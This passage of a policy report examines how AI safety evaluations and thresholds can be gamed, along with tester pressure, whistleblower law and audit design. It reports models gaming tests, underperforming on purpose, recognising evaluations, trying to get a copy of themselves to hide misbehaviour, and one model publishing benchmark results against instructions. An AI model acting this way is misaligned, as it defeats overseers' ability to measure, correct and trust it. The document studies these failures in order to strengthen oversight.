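Choosing a rule would still leave a wide margin of error. Even under the standard method, the confidence interval extends up to the hypothetical threshold of 40 hours. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models and hadn't reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgments on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is a reasonable way to make a best guess,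 but a trend is a poor substitute for a test meant to detect models that depart from the trend.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information, and it therefore cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

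The cheating somewhat reassured METR, because it was fairly obvious and both METR and OpenAI had caught it. A company that can detect crude misconduct may also detect worse misconduct. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

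This makes the low rates that Gray Swan reported in December harder to interpret. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem in the five months after METR's evaluation. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026) argued in September that models were cheating on tests more often and that more capable models did so in more sophisticated ways. A low rate of detected cheating could mean that models rarely cheat or that they hide it well. Testers can help tell which by planting an opportunity to cheat that leaves a trace whenever a model uses it, but this detects only the methods of cheating they anticipated.

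Models can also go outside a test to try to raise their score on it. METR investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. A model can pursue a score this way even if it behaves the same whether or not it knows it is being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

A model with evaluation awareness might behave well because it detects that it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only on the test stand. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed the cars to do this, whereas a model might learn the behavior in training without its developer intending it.

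Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models had recognised evaluations in some scenarios and altered their behaviour. The company acknowledged that its methods of measuring this are imperfect.

Evaluation awareness reduces the evidence that a set of tests provides. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 varied tests. By the rule of thumb above, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. If it recognised 900 of them as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless, only the other 100 are informative, and the upper limit rises to 3%. A developer that doesn't know how many tests the model recognised can't tell which limit applies. Running another 1,000 tests of the same kind would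 add only about 100 informative ones, so making the existing tests more realistic can help more.

METR (2026), an outside evaluator, raised this problem earlier when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. The tests had also missed some minor cases of misbehaviour, which suggested that there could be others. These weaknesses made METR less confident in the tests, but in the March version of its review it still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

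OpenAI made a similar concession about its own model in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report it published on 3 September and revised six days later. In the change log, OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The report also has a section on *verbalized metagaming*, OpenAI's term for when a model reasons in its written working about how someone will grade or reward it.

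That measure covers only what a model writes down, so it may miss a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. It could also stop working if developers used it as a target, because training models to stop writing about graders would lower the count even if the models still recognised tests just as often. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training puts pressure on a model to conceal its intentions.

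A test doesn't always become invalid when its subject recognises it. Students know when they are sitting an exam, and the exam still measures what they know because they want to do well. Awareness is a greater problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model deceives its user, because these are meant to show what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. It is also a problem for tests of ability if the model has a reason to do badly. According to Kumari, Anthropic's report says that a model could underperform on a test of dangerous abilities because a person told it to or by its own choice, and that it might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

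Anthropic has responded by making its tests more realistic, partly by basing scenarios on transcripts of its staff's work with its models. It also intends to keep using evidence from sources that don't depend on a test being realistic, such as monitoring models after release. Monitoring has gaps too, and Anthropic concedes that models may understand them better than its researchers believe.

### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

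AI companies used to argue that a model was safe because it couldn't do anything very dangerous, as Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer in January 2025. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example that a model that couldn't do well on a biology quiz could hardly help anyone build a bioweapon. The argument was probably sound for the models of 2023, which failed at so many related tasks that a hidden ability to help with bioweapons was implausible. It weakened as models mastered the easier tests, and several experts were already warning that it would soon fail.

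Passing a test shows that a model can do something, provided that it didn't cheat or remember the answer. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. It could also mean that a correct answer was marked wrong, or that the model refused or deliberately did worse than it could.

Suppose that 50 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test gives a high score to 60% of the dangerous models and to none of the safe ones. All 30 models with high scores are then dangerous, but so are 20 of the 70 models with low scores, or 29%. A low score therefore reduces the probability of danger from 50% to 29%, which is useful but far from enough to show that a model is safe.

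Safeguards can also hide a model's ability from outside testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A low score would have fairly described what an ordinary customer gets, but it would have shown little about what someone could do after getting round the safeguards or stealing the model. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had access to both the finished product and a version without the usual guardrails.

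When a high score triggers a duty, the developer has an incentive to keep the score low, which adds to this problem. Customers and rivals can expose a score inflated to sell a model by trying the model themselves, but customers have little reason to check whether a model is better at making weapons than the company claims.

Lowering a score is also easier than raising it. Doing well on a difficult test takes a better model, the answers or a way to cheat, whereas a developer that wants a low score can simply stop looking for the prompts and tools that bring out the model's best performance. In the notch model, this means that each point of under-reporting takes little effort, which makes avoidance worthwhile for more developers.

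Developers have some reasons to accept a high score on a dangerous-capability test. Security companies will pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a developer whose model later causes harm will regret underestimating it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without conclusive evidence, which shows that a company doesn't always choose the more convenient interpretation of its results. These reasons are probably stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, which have no legitimate buyers.

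If a developer never specifies what score would be too high, outsiders cannot judge whether a result was low enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next biology threshold, but asked what higher score would have triggered it. Teams using the model had produced better work than before, and no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a figure set in advance, Anthropic could see a score of 5 and then decide that the threshold was 6.

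## Staff of AI developers: testimony, surveys and workplace data

The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold usually work for the company that wants to release it. Evidence on whether deadlines or thresholds affect their judgement comes mostly from anonymous sources in newspapers and from people who have resigned. There is better data on how programmers respond to targets, but it isn't specific to safety testers.

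### Testing to a launch date

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. In a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished, three anonymous sources said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Testers fitted the evaluations into one week, despite employees' complaints. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

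OpenAI disputed the conclusion but not the main facts. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed", and that the team was rethinking its approach. In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. Testers could therefore have reported alarming results without stopping the launch, which probably made such results easier to report.

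This is the strongest evidence that a deadline has put safety tests under time pressure, because the testing team's representative confirmed it. It isn't evidence that anyone changed a result. Staff had expected the model to pass, and no source claimed that it should have failed.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) puts the number of sources at eight, and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who used the word "reckless". According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the model being tested was o3, and people involved said they lacked resources. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

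That is a reasonable answer for tests with fixed questions, because software can run in a day tests that might take people weeks. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to test for. If a team has a 10% chance each week of discovering a hidden danger, it has a 94% chance of finding it within 26 weeks, but only a 10% chance within one.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI will accept delay. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had withdrawn an internal model that had published benchmark results against instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes an employee, known online as Roon, who was pleased that OpenAI had withdrawn the model "at expense to internal acceleration". But public praise from a current employee is weak evidence of what testers experience.

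### People who resigned

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said he had seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Since he left before the GPT-4o launch, his account is separate evidence of the same problem. Jan Leike, who co-led one of OpenAI's safety teams, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

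In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his claim that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. His posts reached over 100 million people overnight. He specialised in pretraining, the first and most computing-intensive stage of building a model, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, so he wasn't well placed to know whether testers were under pressure. He told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. But he worried that pressure to move fast could lead teams to skip steps in oversight.

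Coxon had little financial reason to exaggerate. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and he criticised OpenAI while still owning shares in it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. At least one senior employee felt able to agree in public, though a junior tester might not.

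The clearest evidence of a threat to staff concerns what they may say after leaving the company. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. This threat was coercive, but it would have suppressed public criticism rather than a test result.

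In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections* quotes their statement that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation". Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, so the letter provides little evidence about other companies.

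Retaliation can be hard to prove, as a case at OpenAI shows. In January 2026, the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her objections played no part in the decision and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, argue that uncertainty about why someone was fired discourages other staff from speaking up.

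### No survey with a known response rate

People who resign in protest are probably unhappier than the average employee, while those who stay may keep quiet to protect their jobs and shares. A good survey could show how common pressure over safety is, but there appears to be none with a published sample and response rate that covers either this pressure or fear of retaliation among AI company staff.

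AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has invited staff at six leading developers to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. It developed the survey with Coventry University and has promised a report. Respondents don't have to say where they work, which protects them but could make it impossible to calculate a response rate for each company.

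The response rate would matter a great deal. Suppose 200 of a company's 4,000 employees answer and 120 of them say they fear retaliation. That is 60% of respondents, but the share among all staff could be anywhere from 3% to 98%, depending on how many of the other 3,800 fear it too.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes to AI, but the sample wasn't limited to company staff. AIWI has collected six named and 16 anonymous cases of people who spoke up in AI and technology companies. These cases can show what happened to particular people but not how often it happens.

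### A mandate to double output

The best workplace data come from ordinary programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within 12 months. The measure was the number of merged *pull requests* per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the program.

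He and colleagues followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't account for all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI with coworkers whose use didn't change, and their main estimate was that adoption increased pull requests 1.46 times.

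A programmer could double the count without doing more work by splitting every change in two. He and colleagues found no sign of this:

- The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.
- Output barely changed when the company announced the target. It rose as individual developers started using AI.
- New features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance.
- Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

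The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and the share they merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%. These figures don't measure how useful the new code was, but they are good evidence that developers weren't merely inflating the count.

The downside was less human review, which the target didn't measure. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered much of the gap. Because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled, the number without human review rose about ninefold. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were about 310, of which about 99 had none.

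Safety testers are in a similar position to the reviewers. If a company produces models twice as fast but employs only 50% more testers, each tester has a third more work, even if nobody has set them a target. The comparison is indirect, because the evidence comes from one unusually enthusiastic company with unlimited AI tools. The target also applied to the whole organisation, so it probably put less pressure on each person than a Wells Fargo sales quota did.

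### Rankings of AI use

Some technology companies have also set targets for using AI, and their employees have gamed those targets. The Decoder reports that Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and kept internal leaderboards of how many tokens staff used. Employees told the Financial Times that some colleagues ran an AI tool just to raise their totals. The Tom's Hardware article *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* describes similar behaviour at Meta and Microsoft.

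Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that an unofficial leaderboard at Meta ranked about 85,000 workers, who used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The leaderboard came down after press coverage. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, says Amazon reportedly closed one too.

Amazon had told staff that these figures wouldn't affect performance reviews, but some employees believed that managers looked at them anyway. People may therefore game a number even when no formal penalty is tied to it. The reports don't show how many employees did so.

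Employees could inflate token counts much more easily than pull request counts. A reviewer may reject a pointless pull request, but an employee can use millions of tokens by giving an AI agent pointless work at the company's expense. Similarly, a company that ranked its safety teams by the number of evaluations they completed would probably get many short evaluations.

### Protection for a tester with bad news

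California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting safety problems. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), a *covered employee* may report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so employees who test models for dangerous abilities should qualify. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but not proof. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the necessary authority, but the section doesn't mention journalists.

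If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That would help employees in many disputes over motive. It might not have helped the executive OpenAI dismissed, because a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

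Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, update them monthly and share the reports with directors every quarter.

The law protects testers who report falsified results better than those who report rushed tests. Suppose a framework requires safeguards at a score of 50, a model scores 60, and a manager publishes 48 to avoid them. That would probably violate SB 53, so any employee could report it. Suppose instead that the manager cuts the tests from six months to a week. If the framework never promised a minimum time, there may be no violation to report, and to be protected, a tester would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic risk. A developer that writes a vague framework therefore limits what its staff can safely report.

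LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies other gaps. Companies often hire contractors to test models, but the law doesn't protect contractors or outside evaluators. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed contractors from the bill. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained models above the law's compute threshold, so testers at other companies couldn't be sure the law covered them.

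New York's general whistleblower law is broader, according to LawAI. It covers contractors as well as employees, and they can report a danger to a single person. The European Union's whistleblower directive also protects whistleblowers' family members, which could matter where both partners work in AI. A US federal bill that would cover current and former employees and contractors was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

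OpenAI publishes its own whistleblowing policy, which prohibits retaliation. Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic had described its reporting channels but hadn't yet published its full policy.

### Reporting a crossing too readily

Testers could also exaggerate a danger to avoid blame if something went wrong later. Suppose a tester expects a penalty of 20 for missing a dangerous model and 1 for raising a false alarm. The tester is better off raising the alarm whenever the chance of danger is above about 5%. If a launch date increases the penalty for a false alarm to 10, the tester is better off staying quiet until the chance reaches a third. The same person could therefore report too readily at one company and too reluctantly at another.

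There appears to be no documented case of a tester at an AI company exaggerating a result for this reason. In the closest examples, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High and Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4, each without proof that its model had crossed the threshold. But the companies made these decisions openly, and a careful rule may well require safeguards when danger is only possible.

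SB 53 gives companies some reason to keep staff informed, because doing so can prevent unnecessary reports. LawAI points out that an employee who doesn't know that the company has already reported an urgent incident may report it again. LawAI is more worried that an employee who can't tell whether a new kind of risk could harm more than 50 people may decide not to report it.

### Comparison with coercive public programmes

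| Condition in the worst public programmes | Evidence from AI companies |
|---|---|
| Superiors imposed a number or deadline | Present: OpenAI's leaders set the GPT-4o launch date |
| Staff faced severe penalties for missing it | Unknown for testers; the threat to Kokotajlo's shares concerned public criticism |
| Staff couldn't meet it honestly | Disputed: OpenAI says a week was enough |
| People couldn't refuse or leave | Mostly absent for employees, several of whom resigned publicly; unknown for contractors |
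| Nobody outside would act on complaints | Partly absent: the press has acted, but the legal protection has gaps |

There is good evidence of deadline pressure at OpenAI in 2024, but no published evidence that any AI developer threatened a tester to change a result. The lack of such evidence is only mildly reassuring, since misconduct at Wells Fargo went on for years before outsiders acted, and confidentiality agreements can keep AI staff from describing what they saw. Personnel records would be more informative than further resignation letters, because they could show whether testers whose findings delayed a release later received smaller bonuses or fewer promotions than their colleagues. Other testers would probably have noticed such a pattern, even if no manager had ever made a threat.

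## Audits and rule designs meant to limit gaming

A safety rule is fragile if it depends on employees who are afraid to report bad news. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested ways to make rules harder to game, and each works against some kinds of gaming but not others. Only independent auditing backed by surprise re-checks has been tested against gaming in a randomised trial.

| Remedy | Gaming it is aimed at | Experience outside AI | Status in AI |
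|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | False or selective reporting | Worked in the Gujarat trial | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028; elsewhere mostly voluntary |
| Undisclosed tests | Preparing only for the test | Part of the Gujarat reform; Chicago's retests caught cheating | Some benchmarks hide questions; a legal duty is only an idea |
| Several measures | Neglecting whatever one measure leaves out | Common, but English hospitals still gamed them | Developers choose their own sets of tests |
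| Graduated duties | Shading a score near a threshold | Income tax bands; teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh | A few large steps |
| Purpose clauses and revision | Following the wording but defeating the purpose; outdated numbers | Tax law; US export controls | Partly in EU and Californian law |
| Reviewed safety arguments | Convenient tests and interpretations | Offshore oil and military aircraft | Proposed as a legal requirement |

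### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Gujarat reform stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, whereas most of the new arrangements for AI still let developers do both.

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that the law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. From January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require that they be read on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

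Under these terms, a developer can't pay extra for a favorable report, but it can still hire a different auditor the next year. An auditor who charges $2 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years has $8 million in later fees at stake when writing the first report. Illinois could remove this pressure fairly easily by assigning and paying the auditors itself, because it will already be charging large developers a fee to pay for administering the law.

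The state also sees less than the auditor does, because the developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days and sends the attorney general a redacted copy. The developer has to keep the full version, which the state could presumably demand in a lawsuit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the audit as checking compliance with the law's framework requirements. An honest auditor could therefore approve a developer that fully follows a weak safety framework.

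CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes the technology coalition TechNet's complaint that the bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House 110–0. Daniel Didech, its sponsor in the House, said in reply to TechNet that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the audits. But Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors at first, since accountants may not know enough about AI safety and AI researchers may never have done a formal audit.

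A 2025 draft of California's AB 1405, which the legislation tracker LegiPlex reproduces, proposed a state register of AI auditors. Auditors would list the kinds of system they could audit and any qualifications they wished to mention, and describe their procedures in enough detail for others to judge them. Such a register helps developers find competent auditors, but it could also help them find lenient ones.

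In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft federal law that would require audits twice a year. A federal centre would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have barred states from imposing new audit duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan changed this provision on 19 November to preserve stronger state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she is also adding audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, and may proceed without Obernolte.

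*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a discussion on 1 December at which neither Utah legislator Doug Fiefia nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Fiefia said Utah was considering mandatory audits and how to handle the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, said lawmakers first had to decide what an AI audit would measure.

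### Evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. Their promises included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks this promise risks embarrassment but not a fine.

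Anthropic and OpenAI had already gone further. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own money.

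Control over publication matters as much as payment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Both companies have trade secrets to protect, but details of how they trained a model can also be the best evidence of its risks.

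On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how models behave after training.
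- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

These investigations are useful, and the evaluators can see source code and training data when an assignment requires it. However, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (HeadTopics, 2026), a repost of an NPR article, quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation.

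Staff may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them said staff were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. An outsider can't tell which account is right, but an employee deciding whether to contact an evaluator has to consider both.

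### How much an audit can establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, which they considered industry best practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information and assess the company as a whole. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and think AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

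OpenAI's evaluators seem to fall between the first two levels. They get deep access to particular systems, but four separate assignments don't amount to an assessment of the whole company.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of American public companies. Those companies still choose and pay their accountants, but the board's inspectors re-examine some finished audits, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. AI has no auditor of auditors yet, though OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

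An accurate audit can go out of date when the company changes the model or its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. With an annual audit, a developer could replace its model a month after the auditor leaves and cite the old report for the next 11 months.

### Tests that developers can't rehearse

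Developers can't train a model on test questions they haven't seen, so hidden questions make it harder to raise a score by memorising answers. Varying the test procedure makes it harder to build a product that behaves well only during the test, as Volkswagen did. The random back-checks in Gujarat also relied on surprise, though the trial can't separate the effect of surprise from that of the other reforms.

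Critics can reasonably object to secret test tasks on the grounds that people are entitled to know what the law requires, which is in line with Schauer's case for numerical speed limits. The way exams are run partly answers this objection, since students know the syllabus and the pass mark in advance but not the questions. A regulator could likewise publish which dangerous ability it is testing, the kind of task and the score that triggers a duty, and keep only the particular tasks secret.

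Luck is a harder fairness problem when regulators test models on randomly chosen tasks. Suppose a regulator draws 50 tasks from a large collection, and a duty applies to models that solve at least half. Chance typically moves a score by about 7 percentage points, so a model that could solve 45% of the collection might trigger the duty while one that could solve 55% escaped it. With 500 tasks, the typical error falls to about 2 points. The regulator could also allow a retest on new tasks, but it should average the results, because a developer that could keep its lowest score would have a better chance of escaping the duty with each retest.

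Test tasks are also hard to keep secret. If a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record every task, so the evaluator needs either a secure place to run the model or new tasks for each test. Secrecy prevents outsiders from finding faulty tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, so regulators should publish the tasks once they stop using them.

Hidden tests also don't solve evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise an artificial situation without having seen it before.

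### More than one measure

Using several measures can make shading more expensive, depending on how the rule combines them. In the original notch example, a developer whose model scored 53 could spend about 6 to report just under 50 and avoid a duty costing 10. Suppose the regulator uses four tests instead, the model scores 53 on each, and shading still costs 2 per point:

| When the duty starts | What the developer must shade | Cost | Worth it to avoid a duty of 10? |
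|---|---|---|---|
| When any test reaches 50 | About 3 points on all four | About 24 | No |
| When all four tests reach 50 | About 3 points on one | About 6 | Yes |
| When the average reaches 50 | About 12 points in total | About 24, or 6 if one test costs only 0.5 per point | Only if one test is cheap to shade |

A rule that applies only when all four tests are met is no better than a single test, because a company can escape it by failing any one of them. The 2022 chip rule had this weakness, so Nvidia needed to lower only the interconnect speed. SB 53's stricter duties also apply only to developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, though few companies would give up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue to avoid them.

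The "any test" version also raises the risk of false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly putting a safe model above the threshold, at least one of four independent tests will do so about 19% of the time. A regulator could reduce these false alarms by retesting models that trigger the duty.

The calculation for the "any test" version also assumes that shading each test takes the developer separate effort. If the model recognises all four tests, or if one instruction makes it do worse on everything, the fourth test adds very little.

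Adding measures makes gaming harder because people have more to manipulate, but it doesn't end gaming if a few results determine most of the penalty, as they did in the star ratings. People can also still neglect work that no measure covers, such as the follow-up appointments at the English eye clinic.

### Duties that rise gradually

A regulator can also remove the sudden jump in cost. Suppose the duty in the notch example costs nothing at a score of 50 and rises by 1 for each further point, up to the full 10 at a score of 60. Shading still costs 2 per point.

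| True score | Saving from reporting just under 50: single threshold | Saving: graduated duty | Cost of shading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 10 | 1 | About 2 |
| 53 | 10 | 3 | About 6 |
| 55 | 10 | 5 | About 10 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | About 20 |

Under the single threshold, a developer at 51 gains about 8 by shading. Under the graduated duty, it loses about 1, because one point of shading saves only 1 and still costs 2. The same is true of every point between 50 and 60, so no developer shades.

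Phasing in the duty works only if it rises slowly enough. If shading costs 0.5 per point, each point of shading within the phase-in saves twice what it costs, and developers with true scores up to 70 would report 50, as they would with a single threshold. The phase-in must span more points than the cost of the full duty divided by the cost of shading one point, which is 5 points when shading costs 2 per point and 20 when it costs 0.5. Low scores on dangerous-ability tests probably cost little to produce, so AI rules might need a very long phase-in.

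Many safeguards also can't be increased gradually. For example, a company either checks customers' identities or doesn't. The regulator could divide the duty into ten safeguards costing 1 each and require one more at every point from 50 to 59. Each step would still be a small notch, but only developers within half a point above it would be tempted to drop below it. The 2023 chip rule had only two steps, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the lower one.

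A gradual duty can also leave a dangerous model with too little protection. If models become seriously dangerous at 50, one that scores 55 shouldn't have only half the safeguards. The regulator could start the phase-in at 40 and require everything by 50, but this would burden some developers whose models are safe. In return, a 3-point scoring error would change the duty by about 30% of its full amount, whereas with a single cutoff it could add or remove the whole duty.

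Income taxes use bands for much the same reason, since a higher rate applies only to income above each limit. The bonuses in Andhra Pradesh similarly paid teachers for each point of improvement. These examples show that graduated schemes are workable, but not how AI developers would respond to one.

### Stating the purpose and revising the number

A *purpose clause* requires courts and regulators to interpret a rule according to its aim. Suppose a company trains two models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and sells them as one service that sends each question to whichever model would answer it better. Neither model exceeds California's threshold of 10^26 operations, but their combined total does. A clause covering models that a company builds to work together, or any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid the law's requirements, could bring them under the law.

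Several countries, including Canada, Australia and the UK, have similar anti-avoidance rules in tax law. The European Commission's power to designate models below the compute threshold has some of the same effect.

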